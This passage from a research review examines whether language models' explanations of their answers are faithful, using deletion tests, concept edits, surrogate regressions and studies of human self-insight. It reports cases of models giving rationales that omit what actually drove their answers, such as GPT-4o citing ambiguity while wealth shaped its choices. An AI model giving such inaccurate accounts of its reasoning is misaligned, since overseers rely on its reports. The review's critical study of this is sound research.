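The supporting features may have mattered so little because the text is redundant. An AG News item has a headline and a short summary, and a capable language model can recognise business news without its most typical words. The result provides hardly any evidence that DeepSeek-R1 depends on these words, though it does not show that the model ignores them when they are present.

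The large improvement after removing contradicting features has a simpler cause. These features are evidence against the class that the linear classifier predicts, and comparable classifiers are correct on about 90 per cent of AG News items, so removing the features usually removes evidence against the correct label. In the example headline, removing "satellite", "launch" and "chip" leaves "maker's shares fall after delay", which hardly anyone would file under Science/Technology. The procedure gives the language model information from the classifier, so we would expect higher accuracy from any model that uses the words in its input.

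The improvement does show that DeepSeek-R1's answers depend on these words. Removing them corrected about a quarter of the roughly 1,090 answers that were wrong after random removal. Rationales for wrong answers also mention contradicting features more often, so some of those rationales may correctly report what caused the error. Patil does not say whether the corrected items are the ones whose rationales had mentioned the removed words. A more useful test of faithfulness would split each item's reference features into those the rationale mentions and those it omits, and remove each group separately. If removing the mentioned words had no greater effect than removing the omitted ones, the rationales would not be reliable evidence of which words the model uses.

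### Scoring teachers' feedback

In a larger study, *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) let language models choose the text to delete. They used transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools, divided into 6,005 segments of about 15 minutes, with 4,775 for training and 1,230 for testing. A trained observer had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7.

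The study compared two kinds of model. Eight were small language models from the BERT family, trained to predict the observers' ratings. SHAP then estimated how much each sentence contributed to the predicted score. The other nine were general models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen families, which scored the segments from a prompt with seven examples. In a separate request, each of these nine models received a segment with numbered sentences and a score, and had to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score.

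Unlike ordinary rationales, the lists contain sentence numbers instead of reasons. The prompted models were also told that an expert had given the score, although a model had predicted it. They were therefore explaining what was presented as another rater's judgement, which makes the results harder to interpret as a test of self-knowledge.

SHAP's lists and the prompted models' lists had little in common. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.085, or about 1.6 shared sentences between two lists of ten, and their average rank correlation was 0.062. Both methods picked mostly the teacher's sentences (74.0 per cent for SHAP and 79.5 per cent for the prompted models), but they picked mostly different ones.

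For the deletion test, Bueno and colleagues removed the ten sentences one at a time, starting with the most important, and had the same model score the segment again. The table shows the average drop in the score per deleted sentence for the six models that they also tested with random deletions. A negative number means that the score rose. The last column gives the standard deviation of each model's scores on the intact segments:

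| Model | Listed sentences | Random sentences | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base (trained) | 0.0219 | 0.0075 | 0.28 |
| BERT large (trained) | 0.0329 | 0.0082 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTaV3 large (trained) | 0.0049 | −0.0064 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | 0.0174 | −0.0076 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small (prompted) | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 235B (prompted) | 0.0388 | −0.0036 | 1.13 |

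Qwen3 235B had the largest drop of all 17 models, which came from sentences it had chosen itself. Yet its lists shared few sentences with SHAP's, so a check that used SHAP's sentences as reference features would have given it a coverage of about 0.17. Low overlap with another model's features is therefore not evidence that a language model has misreported what it uses.

Part of the drop for Qwen3 235B may come from how the program handled short lists, because the model often listed fewer than ten sentences and more than a third of the total drop came with the tenth deletion. The average drop over the first nine deletions was still 0.027, far more than for random sentences.

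### Whether SHAP was more faithful

Bueno and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than those of the prompted models. The mean drop per sentence was about 0.018 for the eight trained models and 0.017 for the nine prompted ones. For the six models in the table, subtracting the random drop gives the prompted models the larger average, 0.023 against 0.017.

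Measuring the drops against the spread of each model's scores changes the comparison. The trained models' scores were rarely far from the middle of the scale, so a small shift is large relative to their spread. Over ten deletions, their scores fell by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for the prompted models. These figures support the researchers' conclusion, but the raw drops do not, and the study gives no reason to prefer either measure.

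Both sets of figures are also signed averages, so the effects of deleting sentences that raise a score and sentences that lower it cancel out. If deleting one sentence lowers the score by half a point and deleting another raises it by half a point, the average is zero although both sentences mattered. The absolute size of each change would have been a better measure of influence. The prompted models could also give only whole-number scores, so a small influence on a single segment would usually not have shown up.

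A more basic problem is that no model received both kinds of explanation. Bueno and colleagues applied SHAP only to the trained models and asked only the prompted models to list the sentences behind their scores, so a difference in results could come from the explanation method or from the model. They did, however, test each method's sentences on the other kind of model. Deleting the sentences the prompted models chose had little effect on the trained models, while deleting SHAP's top sentence often changed the prompted models' scores immediately. This is better evidence for SHAP, but deletions may affect prompted models more in general, since the researchers note that these models rely on coherent text.

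The trained models were also poor predictors. Their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from always guessing the median rating. The prompted models did worse, at 1.02 to 1.98. SHAP can accurately describe what such a model responds to, but the sentences it lists are poor evidence of good or bad feedback, so a language model that did not use them would miss little. A model should at least beat a constant guess before its features are used as a reference.

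### Two kinds of explanation for the same model

Fayyaz and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the classroom study. They asked each language model which words had determined its answer, and also computed attributions from the same model's internal activity. They then masked the words from each list and counted how often the answer changed. For comparison, they masked random words and words marked by human annotators. The table includes one of their attribution methods, called saliency, which estimates how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word's internal representation:

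| Model and task | Model's own words | Saliency | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, sentence pairs, after training | 16.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2, sentence pairs, after training | 33.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3, sentence pairs, after training | 22.3% | 45.0% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| Mistral, medical biographies, untrained | 19.3% | 30.3% | 5.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama-2, medical biographies, untrained | 20.6% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 50.5% |
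| Llama-3, medical biographies, untrained | 36.9% | 27.0% | 4.5% | 40.5% |

"Training" means extra training on the classification task, which the models needed for the sentence pairs but not for identifying the occupation in a medical biography. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution is more faithful than asking the model. That holds for five of the six rows here, but on the biographies, Llama-3 depended more on the words it named than on those found by saliency.

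For the sentence pairs, two of the models listed words that mattered less than random ones. This may be partly because models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, so fewer words were masked. The extra training also taught the models to classify but not to explain, which could have made their explanations less connected to their answers.

These differences fit the conclusion of *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that some of this variation came from testing models on tasks they could hardly do.

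The human annotators' words had the largest effect in every row, though they tied with saliency in one. Brandl and Eberle also found that annotators could name words that mattered to a model without knowing how it worked. A deletion test can show that the cited words influenced the answer, as an accurate description requires, but it does not show that the rationale came from self-knowledge.

### Changing whole concepts

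Deleting words is a crude way to change a text, and rationales usually refer to ideas instead of exact words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edit one concept at a time and keep the text natural. In the example headline, they might change the kind of company ("Bakery's shares fall after satellite launch delay") or what happened to it ("Chip maker's hiring stalls after satellite launch delay"). If only the first edit changed the label, a rationale about share prices would be misleading.

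Another language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, suggests other values for them and writes the edited questions. The researchers then compare two numbers for each concept:

- The actual effect is the average difference between the model's answers to the original question and to each edited one. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
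- The implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between the size of each concept's effect on the model's answer and how often the model's explanations cite that concept. The score is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly cite the ones with small effects.

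Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions that invite social stereotypes and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 responses to each version of each question. Because that is a small sample for estimating probabilities, they used a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size and pools the data accordingly. The results were as follows, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

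| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All six scores are positive, so the explanations contained some true information about what influenced the answers. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The social questions come from a set that other researchers designed to provoke unfaithful explanations, so the scores on them are weak evidence about explanations for ordinary questions.

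In one social question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The models were asked which man is generally incompetent, and they almost always replied that this could not be determined.

| Concept | GPT-4o: actual effect | GPT-4o: implied effect | GPT-3.5: actual effect | GPT-3.5: implied effect |
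|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which strongly affected its answer. They always cited what the men were doing, though this hardly affected the answer. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues infer that its caution came partly from safety training that discourages judgements about social groups, while its explanations attributed the caution to the question's ambiguity.

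GPT-4o's faithfulness score for this question was −0.34, and GPT-3.5's was 0.72. But GPT-3.5's explanations also almost never mentioned wealth, which affected its answers about three-quarters as much as what the men were doing. The model became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when the edited question described him as rich. Even on a good test, explanations can score high while omitting an important influence, so Matton and colleagues recommend examining which concepts the explanations leave out.

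The medical questions show similar omissions that don't involve social bias. In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice and then refuses fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10). A doctor could reasonably cite any of these factors, so a reader could not have noticed the mismatch without the edited questions.

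For judging faithfulness, this method has two advantages over coverage of a linear model's words: the list of influences comes from the language model's own answers, and a paraphrase counts as a mention. But it is more expensive and depends on GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes in its edits. When two concepts carry overlapping information, changing only one may not change the answer, just as deleting a word may not when another word is enough to produce the same answer.

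### Whether the tests agree

Researchers have proposed many other tests of faithfulness, and it is unclear how well they work. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked seven of these tests on cases where they had arranged the correct result in advance. For example, they made one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer No when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation only for the first version, so a good test applied to that version should score it higher than "London is the capital."

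Random guessing would rank half of these pairs correctly. Across four tasks and two models, all seven tests often did no better than a random baseline. One of the tests adds random words to the input, the kind of edit that exposed the "greyish building" case. Another checks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. Tests that measured the size of a change did better than those that gave only a yes-or-no result.

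The arranged cases are also imperfect. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's beliefs by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. If a model did not fully accept the new fact, the explanation labeled faithful would misdescribe the model's reasoning, and a test that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. The study also left out the word-deletion measures and Matton and colleagues' concept edits, so the accuracy of those methods on such cases remains unknown.

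Another way to compare tests is to train a model to do better on one and see whether it improves on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their tests concern reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Four of them damage the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, or rephrase it, and then check whether the answer changes.

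The longer account in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training on one of these four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases with one set of questions and 51 of 72 with the other. About 36 improvements would be expected if the tests were unrelated, so they seem to be related, but not closely enough for one to replace another. Some also conflict. Training on the test that inserts mistakes worsened the score on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the first rewards a model for changing its answer and the second rewards it for keeping it.

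Agreement was better with a test that changes the model instead of the text. In that test, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the other four tests and a SHAP-based one in 47 of 55 cases. But the researchers say they did not try to verify whether any of the tests is valid, and tests can agree because they share a fault. Cases with a known correct result, like those of Zaman and Srivastava, are a stricter check.

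## Reference models fitted to the language model's own decisions

Editing a text can show what one answer depends on, but each edit requires another answer from the language model. Researchers can also look for patterns across many answers by collecting the language model's labels for a large number of cases and training a simple model to predict them. This surrogate model can have the same form as Patil's reference model and use the same words as features, but it learns from the language model's labels instead of the editors'.

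In the headline "Chip maker's shares fall after satellite launch delay", the language model in the earlier example relied on "Chip maker's". If it files most headlines with that phrase under Business, a surrogate trained on its answers would learn a large weight for the phrase, and a rationale that truthfully cited the phrase would get credit. Training a classifier on the editors' labels would not push it toward that weight.

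### Two sets of weights for the same cues

Psychologists had already made this change of target in studies of human judgment. A doctor who chooses a treatment or a manager who assesses a job applicant can't observe the quality that matters, so they infer it from visible cues. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, describe the standard account of this process, the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It represents a judgment as a weighted sum of cues:

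judgment = β₀ + β₁ × cue 1 + β₂ × cue 2 + …

A second weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome that the judge is trying to estimate. Its weights describe how the cues relate to the outcome, while the weights in the first sum describe how the judge uses them. Policy capturing means estimating the judge's weights from many judgments about varied cases. Researchers can then ask the judge how much each cue mattered and compare the answer with the estimated weights.

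In these terms, Patil's reference model contains outcome weights, a surrogate contains the judge's weights, and a rationale is the judge's report. Checking whether a rationale covers Patil's features compares the report with the outcome weights, but the rationale's faithfulness depends on how well it matches the judge's weights.

Suppose that a language model estimates how likely borrowers are to repay, using three cues measured on the same scale. All the weights are invented:

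| Cue | Weight for the outcome | Weight in the model's answers | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Years in current job | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The reported weights are identical to the outcome weights, so their correlation is 1. Their correlation with the model's own weights is about −0.97. Subtracting the average of 1/3 from each weight gives 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233 for the reported weights, and −0.233, −0.033 and 0.267 for the model's own. The products of the pairs add up to −0.123, and the squares in each column add up to 0.127, so the correlation is −0.123/0.127.

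The report describes very well what predicts repayment, but it is almost the reverse of what the model does. It would get full marks if checked against the most important cue for the outcome, but none if checked against the most important cue in the surrogate.

### How well people report their own weights

According to the research summarized in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), people have real but partial insight into the weights behind their own decisions, and how much insight they show depends on how researchers measure it. The paper cites a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, and *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992).

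One way to measure self-insight is to see whether people recognise their own weights. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, researchers asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. The doctors were no better at recognising policies they had stated than policies the researchers had computed from their decisions. A stated policy may therefore be a description the doctor put together when asked, rather than stable self-knowledge.

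Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the judge. A mismatch could come from a fault in either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu list three possible causes: the judge lacks insight, the judge is inconsistent, or the cues the researchers measured are not the attributes the judge had in mind.

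Their own results illustrate the third cause. They analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how much they valued seven qualities in AI systems' answers, such as creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who gave priority to a quality tended to prefer answers from systems that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of the same quality computed from the text, so the stated priorities looked informative by only one of the two measures.

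The same mismatch can lower a rationale's score, for example when the rationale cites a film review's enthusiastic tone but the surrogate uses only word counts.

### Predictable decisions that don't follow the outcome

If language models' weights were nearly the same as the outcome's, fitting the reference model to their decisions instead of the outcome would make little difference. Weller and Barkett tested this by fitting the same kind of logistic regression to an institution's decisions and to language models' decisions on the same cases. They compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average weight first. In the example above, the outcome's weights and the model's weights have a cosine of +0.46 despite a correlation of −0.97,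 because all the weights are positive.

The first test used 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described by 45 yes-or-no features. The cosine similarity between the weights fitted to a language model's decisions and those fitted to the court's was above 0.82 for three of the ten language models, including GPT-5.4. It was near zero or negative for four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.06) and GPT-5.4-nano (−0.21). A reference model trained on the court's decisions would therefore be a reasonable stand-in for some language models but useless for others.

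The second test used 600 applications from a well-known German credit dataset, half of them rated good risks and half bad:

| Language model | How predictable its decisions were from the cues (ROC-AUC) | Cosine with the bank's weights | Applicants it rated good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | +0.06 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.93 | −0.03 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.94 | −0.25 | 50.5% |
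| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.94 | −0.04 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.93 | +0.03 | 5.5% |

A simple regression could predict the decisions of all five models well, which shows that they decided systematically. The bank's decisions were less predictable, with a ROC-AUC of 0.78. But the regression weights for the models had almost nothing in common with those for the bank, and the models agreed with the bank's ratings only 44 to 54 per cent of the time. A rationale that faithfully described one of these models would therefore score badly if it were checked against a reference model trained on the bank's labels.

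The individual weights are less certain than the predictability figures suggest, because DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only about 33 of the 600 applicants as good risks. That is a small number for estimating the weights of 20 cues, some of which have several categories.

Weller and Barkett also compared the fitted weights with the importance labels that the models gave to each cue. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, which Weller and Barkett interpret as a divergence between stated and actual weights. The attribute's share of Claude's weights was 0.15 when the model decided without guidance and 0.03 after it had received a description of the bank's policy. Its share of the bank's weights was 0.13. The label would be badly wrong for the guided decisions but not obviously wrong for the unguided ones, so this is weaker evidence of a false report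 than they suggest.

### The attribute a model names and the one that drives its choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested stated reasons against a surrogate more directly. They gave language models pairs of invented options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, with neither option better on all four. Each model had to choose one and name the attribute that had mattered most.

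For each model and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems, with several versions of each problem and repeated answers. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1 and used the difference between the options on each attribute as a feature. An attribute's contribution is this difference multiplied by its fitted weight. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice counts as the driver. With invented weights, one problem could look like this:

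| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | medium | low | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safety | high | low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Durability | low | medium | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Adherence | low | high | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The surrogate predicts drug A, and safety contributes most to that prediction. Efficacy has a larger weight, but the drugs differ less on it. A good report of the model's reasons must therefore reflect the particular case as well as the model's general priorities.

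The study covered four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. On 100 new problems per topic, the surrogates predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices. The attribute the language model named was the driver in 61.0 per cent of cases. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had priorities among the attributes but have only a limited ability to describe them. They call these priorities probabilistic tendencies, not fixed preferences, because answers to the same problem often varied with the order of presentation and from run to run.

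The 61.0 per cent should be compared with a baseline, because a narrator that named any attribute favouring its choice would often be right by luck. If all levels are equally common, the options tie on about a quarter of the attributes. The rejected option must also be better on at least one, so the chosen option usually leads on only one or two. A narrator that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would then name the driver in 59 per cent of cases if it always chose the option with more advantages, and in 77 per cent if the number of advantages made no difference to its choice.

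These percentages apply when the surrogate predicts the choice correctly. If it predicts the wrong option, a reason that suits the actual choice can't match the driver. The real reports therefore matched in at most 61.0/80.4, or 76 per cent, of the correctly predicted cases, which is within the range for the random narrator. Together, the results don't clearly show that the models' reports contained more information about their choices than which attributes favoured the chosen option.

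Individual models differed widely. The same argument implies that GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the driver in 83 to 96 per cent of the correctly predicted policy choices. This is better than the random narrator, but a narrator that knew which attribute people usually care about most could also beat the random narrator. For GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, the figure on software choices was at most 43 per cent.

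Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute was the driver in 61.3 per cent of cases, almost exactly as often as the attribute the model had named along with its choice. Models apparently identified the driver no better when explaining a choice they had just made than when assessing the problem afresh.

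Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were close. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, and 11.0 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the model's actual choice.

The study then checked 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from both options. Removing the surrogate's driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0 per cent. This test is the study's best evidence that the reports left out something important, because it doesn't rely on the surrogate being right. It also shows that many of the named attributes did matter, even when they weren't the main driver.

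### Choices that ignore the model's own numbers

A surrogate can also include influences that no rationale would normally mention. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to compare things by size, such as which of two rivers is longer. They separately asked for the numbers, such as each river's length. A model that used its knowledge would choose the river for which it had given the larger number.

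Often the models did not. Choosing by their own numbers would have given more correct answers than they actually achieved, and the smallest models did barely better than chance. To find out what drove the choices instead, Lehmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a model would choose the first or the second item. It had information about three surface cues:

- which item is more popular, judged by page views
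- which item's name is closer in meaning to words such as "longest", according to standard word representations
- the order of the items, which the regression can learn as a general preference for the first or the second

These cues predicted the choices of the smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, better than the models' own numbers did, but for larger models the numbers were the better predictor. The researchers used cross-validation to test the regression only on choices it was not trained on. The comparison still somewhat favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it separately for each model, question wording and type of item, while the rule based on the models' numbers had no parameters to fit.

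The order of the items had the largest effect. When the researchers balanced the other cues, Qwen3-1.7B was roughly twice as likely to answer correctly if the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. A reference model trained on the correct answers would miss this effect, but a surrogate trained on the language model's choices can learn it.

Lehmann and colleagues did not ask for rationales, but their results suggest how a rationale could be wrong. A small model might choose the Nile because it came first, then explain that the Nile is longer and give accurate lengths for both rivers. That explanation would misstate the reason for the choice. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their choices followed their numbers more consistently.

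### Factors that the language model names itself

In the studies above, the researchers chose the features. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, let the language model supply them, which avoids the mismatch between a rationale's ideas and a surrogate's words. The method has four steps:

1. The language model classifies a text, gives a probability, and lists the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. For a film review, a factor might be the quality of the humour.
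2. A further request condenses several such lists into five factors.
3. A program changes the weights slightly at random and asks the model for a new probability, given the same text and factors but the altered weights. It repeats this many times.
4. A linear model learns to predict the probabilities from the weights.

The linear model's coefficients estimate how much each factor changes the probability near the original answer. Across four language models and three tasks, the linear models' average R², the share of the variation in probabilities they explained, ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. The highest value was for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, where more than half of the variation still did not follow the stated weights linearly.

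The researchers also had a language model rewrite texts to change the factors, for instance by turning "thoroughly uninteresting" into "somewhat engaging". They asked the original model for a new probability and new weights, then used the linear model to predict the probability from the weights. The predictions were better than a constant guess. However, the language model had produced both the weights and the probability, so this result shows that its statements are consistent with each other. A model that decided on a label first and then gave weights to match could be just as consistent.

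Step 3 has a similar limitation. When the prompt gives humour a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the new probability shows how the model responds to that instruction, not how much humour affected the original answer, which was given without it. The 2025 version says that its goal is to study whether the model behaves consistently with its stated reasons, not whether those reasons are causally correct. The abstract of the published version, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, is also more cautiously worded, referring to the model's "reported predictions" and to whether it "appears to behave consistently" with its explanations.

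The comparison with doctors tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Three specialists judged whether factors in digestive disease cases pointed in the direction they expected. Their agreement with the linear models ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini, and their agreement with each other was 0.64.

### When a surrogate's weights can be trusted

A surrogate is evidence about the language model only if it predicts decisions that were not in its training data. With thousands of words as features, a linear model can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still have learned little. It must also predict new decisions more accurately than a constant guess would. In the credit test, always guessing "bad risk" would match 94.5 per cent of DeepSeek-v3.2's decisions without using any information about how it decides.

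Overall agreement can also be misleading because a classifier trained only on the editors' labels would often agree with the language model. DeepSeek-R1 was correct on 84.7 per cent of the news items in Patil's study, and comparable linear classifiers are correct on about 90 per cent. Even if their mistakes never overlapped, such a classifier and DeepSeek-R1 would give the same label to about 75 per cent of the items. Researchers should therefore also test a surrogate separately on the items that the language model labelled differently from the editors, where copying the language model and finding the right label are different tasks.

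Good predictions still don't guarantee that the surrogate uses the same features as the language model. The loan example shows why. Suppose that the three cues tend to rise and fall together, as they may in real applications, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. One decision-maker uses the outcome weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other uses the language model's weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). If the cues have equal variance, the correlation between their scores is:

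r = [0.21 × (1 − ρ) + ρ] / [0.46 × (1 − ρ) + ρ]

Here 0.21 is the sum of the products of the two sets of weights, and 0.46 is the sum of squares of either set. The last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that both decision-makers approve every applicant with an above-average score:

| Correlation between cues (ρ) | Correlation between scores (r) | Applicants on whom they agree |
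|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 89% |

When the cues are strongly related, the two agree on almost nine in ten applicants even though they rank the cues in opposite orders. Invented cases like Freedman and Toni's are useful because researchers can make the attributes vary more independently than they do in real data.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how closely real language models match in their predictions with how closely they match in their reasons. They wanted to know whether researchers could study an open model, whose internal workings they can inspect, in place of a closed one. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they calculated how well one model's confidence in "yes" predicted the other's.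 They then deleted sentences one at a time and calculated how well the effects on one model predicted those on the other.

Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. In every pair, the models agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answer. The closest pair, two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, reached 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for deletions.

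Part of the gap between predictions and deletions arises because two models that usually answer correctly will both be confident in "yes" on one group of questions and in "no" on the other. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² for predictions was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions with one of the two correct answers and 0.35 among questions with the other. When Chlenski and colleagues took the correct answer into account, the gap narrowed, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. The finding is therefore mainly that overall agreement overstates how similar the models are, and less that models agree closely but for different reasons.

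The study's surrogates were other language models, so its figures don't measure how well a linear surrogate would do. They do show that even models of similar design may rely on different sentences. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90 for average attention, but they predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletions, so similar internal measurements don't guarantee similar reasons either.

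A surrogate also describes the language model only under the conditions in which researchers collected its answers. In Weller and Barkett's credit test, telling the models about the bank's policy raised the average share of weight on the applicant's checking account from 0.18 to 0.35. If researchers collect labels with one prompt and rationales with another, they may be comparing the rationales with the wrong weights.

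The most serious limitation is that the words a surrogate uses to predict the language model's answers may not cause those answers. Suppose a language model has memorized the editors' correct labels for a news archive and ignores the words in each item. A surrogate trained on its answers would be identical to Patil's reference model, and the language model could still get a high score by citing "shares" for Business items. Training the surrogate on the language model's answers helps when those answers depart from the correct labels in some regular way. Otherwise, researchers still need to edit the text to find out whether the cited words affect the answers.

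### Reports tested against known weights

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving a language model weights they have chosen themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice. One, called Macbeth, always chose between two flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.

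They then trained both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The examples showed which option the decision-maker preferred but never the weights. To check that the training had worked, the researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the decision-makers' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

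Finally, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and the learned weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row controls for guessing. A model that knows what people usually want could guess that Macbeth prefers large flats with high ceilings. Because the weights were random, he was just as likely to prefer small flats with low ceilings, so such a guess should be right only by chance. But the training might not have fully replaced the models' ordinary preferences, and a guess could then match whatever remained of them. The original models had the same general knowledge and received the same questions,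 so if guessing explained the accurate reports, their answers should have matched the learned weights about as well, but they hardly matched at all.

The models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of self-knowledge than any comparison with an ordinary reference model, where general knowledge and self-knowledge lead to the same report.

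A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights. It should be compared with a figure somewhat below 1, because the researchers estimated the learned weights from only 50 choices each. A model that reported the researchers' chosen weights exactly would have scored 0.84 or 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation in studies of people is about 0.80, close to what the models achieved after further training.

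For that further training, the researchers gave the models correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the models could not repeat weights from the examples. The training also improved the models' reports about choices for 100 new decision-makers, for whom they had not been taught any weights. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But the control for guessing doesn't apply to these choices, because the models made them using general knowledge of what such characters would want, and the same knowledge could produce an accurate report.

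Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models look inward to find their weights. Training on the choices may have created a separate tendency to describe those preferences correctly. If so, a later change in how a model chose might leave its reports unchanged and therefore inaccurate. The study also asked the models directly for numbers, which shows what they could report, not what they would mention in an ordinary rationale.

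## What the scores can be used for

Some uses of rationales and their scores don't depend on how the language model reached its answer. For example, an editor deciding which labels to double-check only needs a sign that a label is wrong.

### Flagging likely errors

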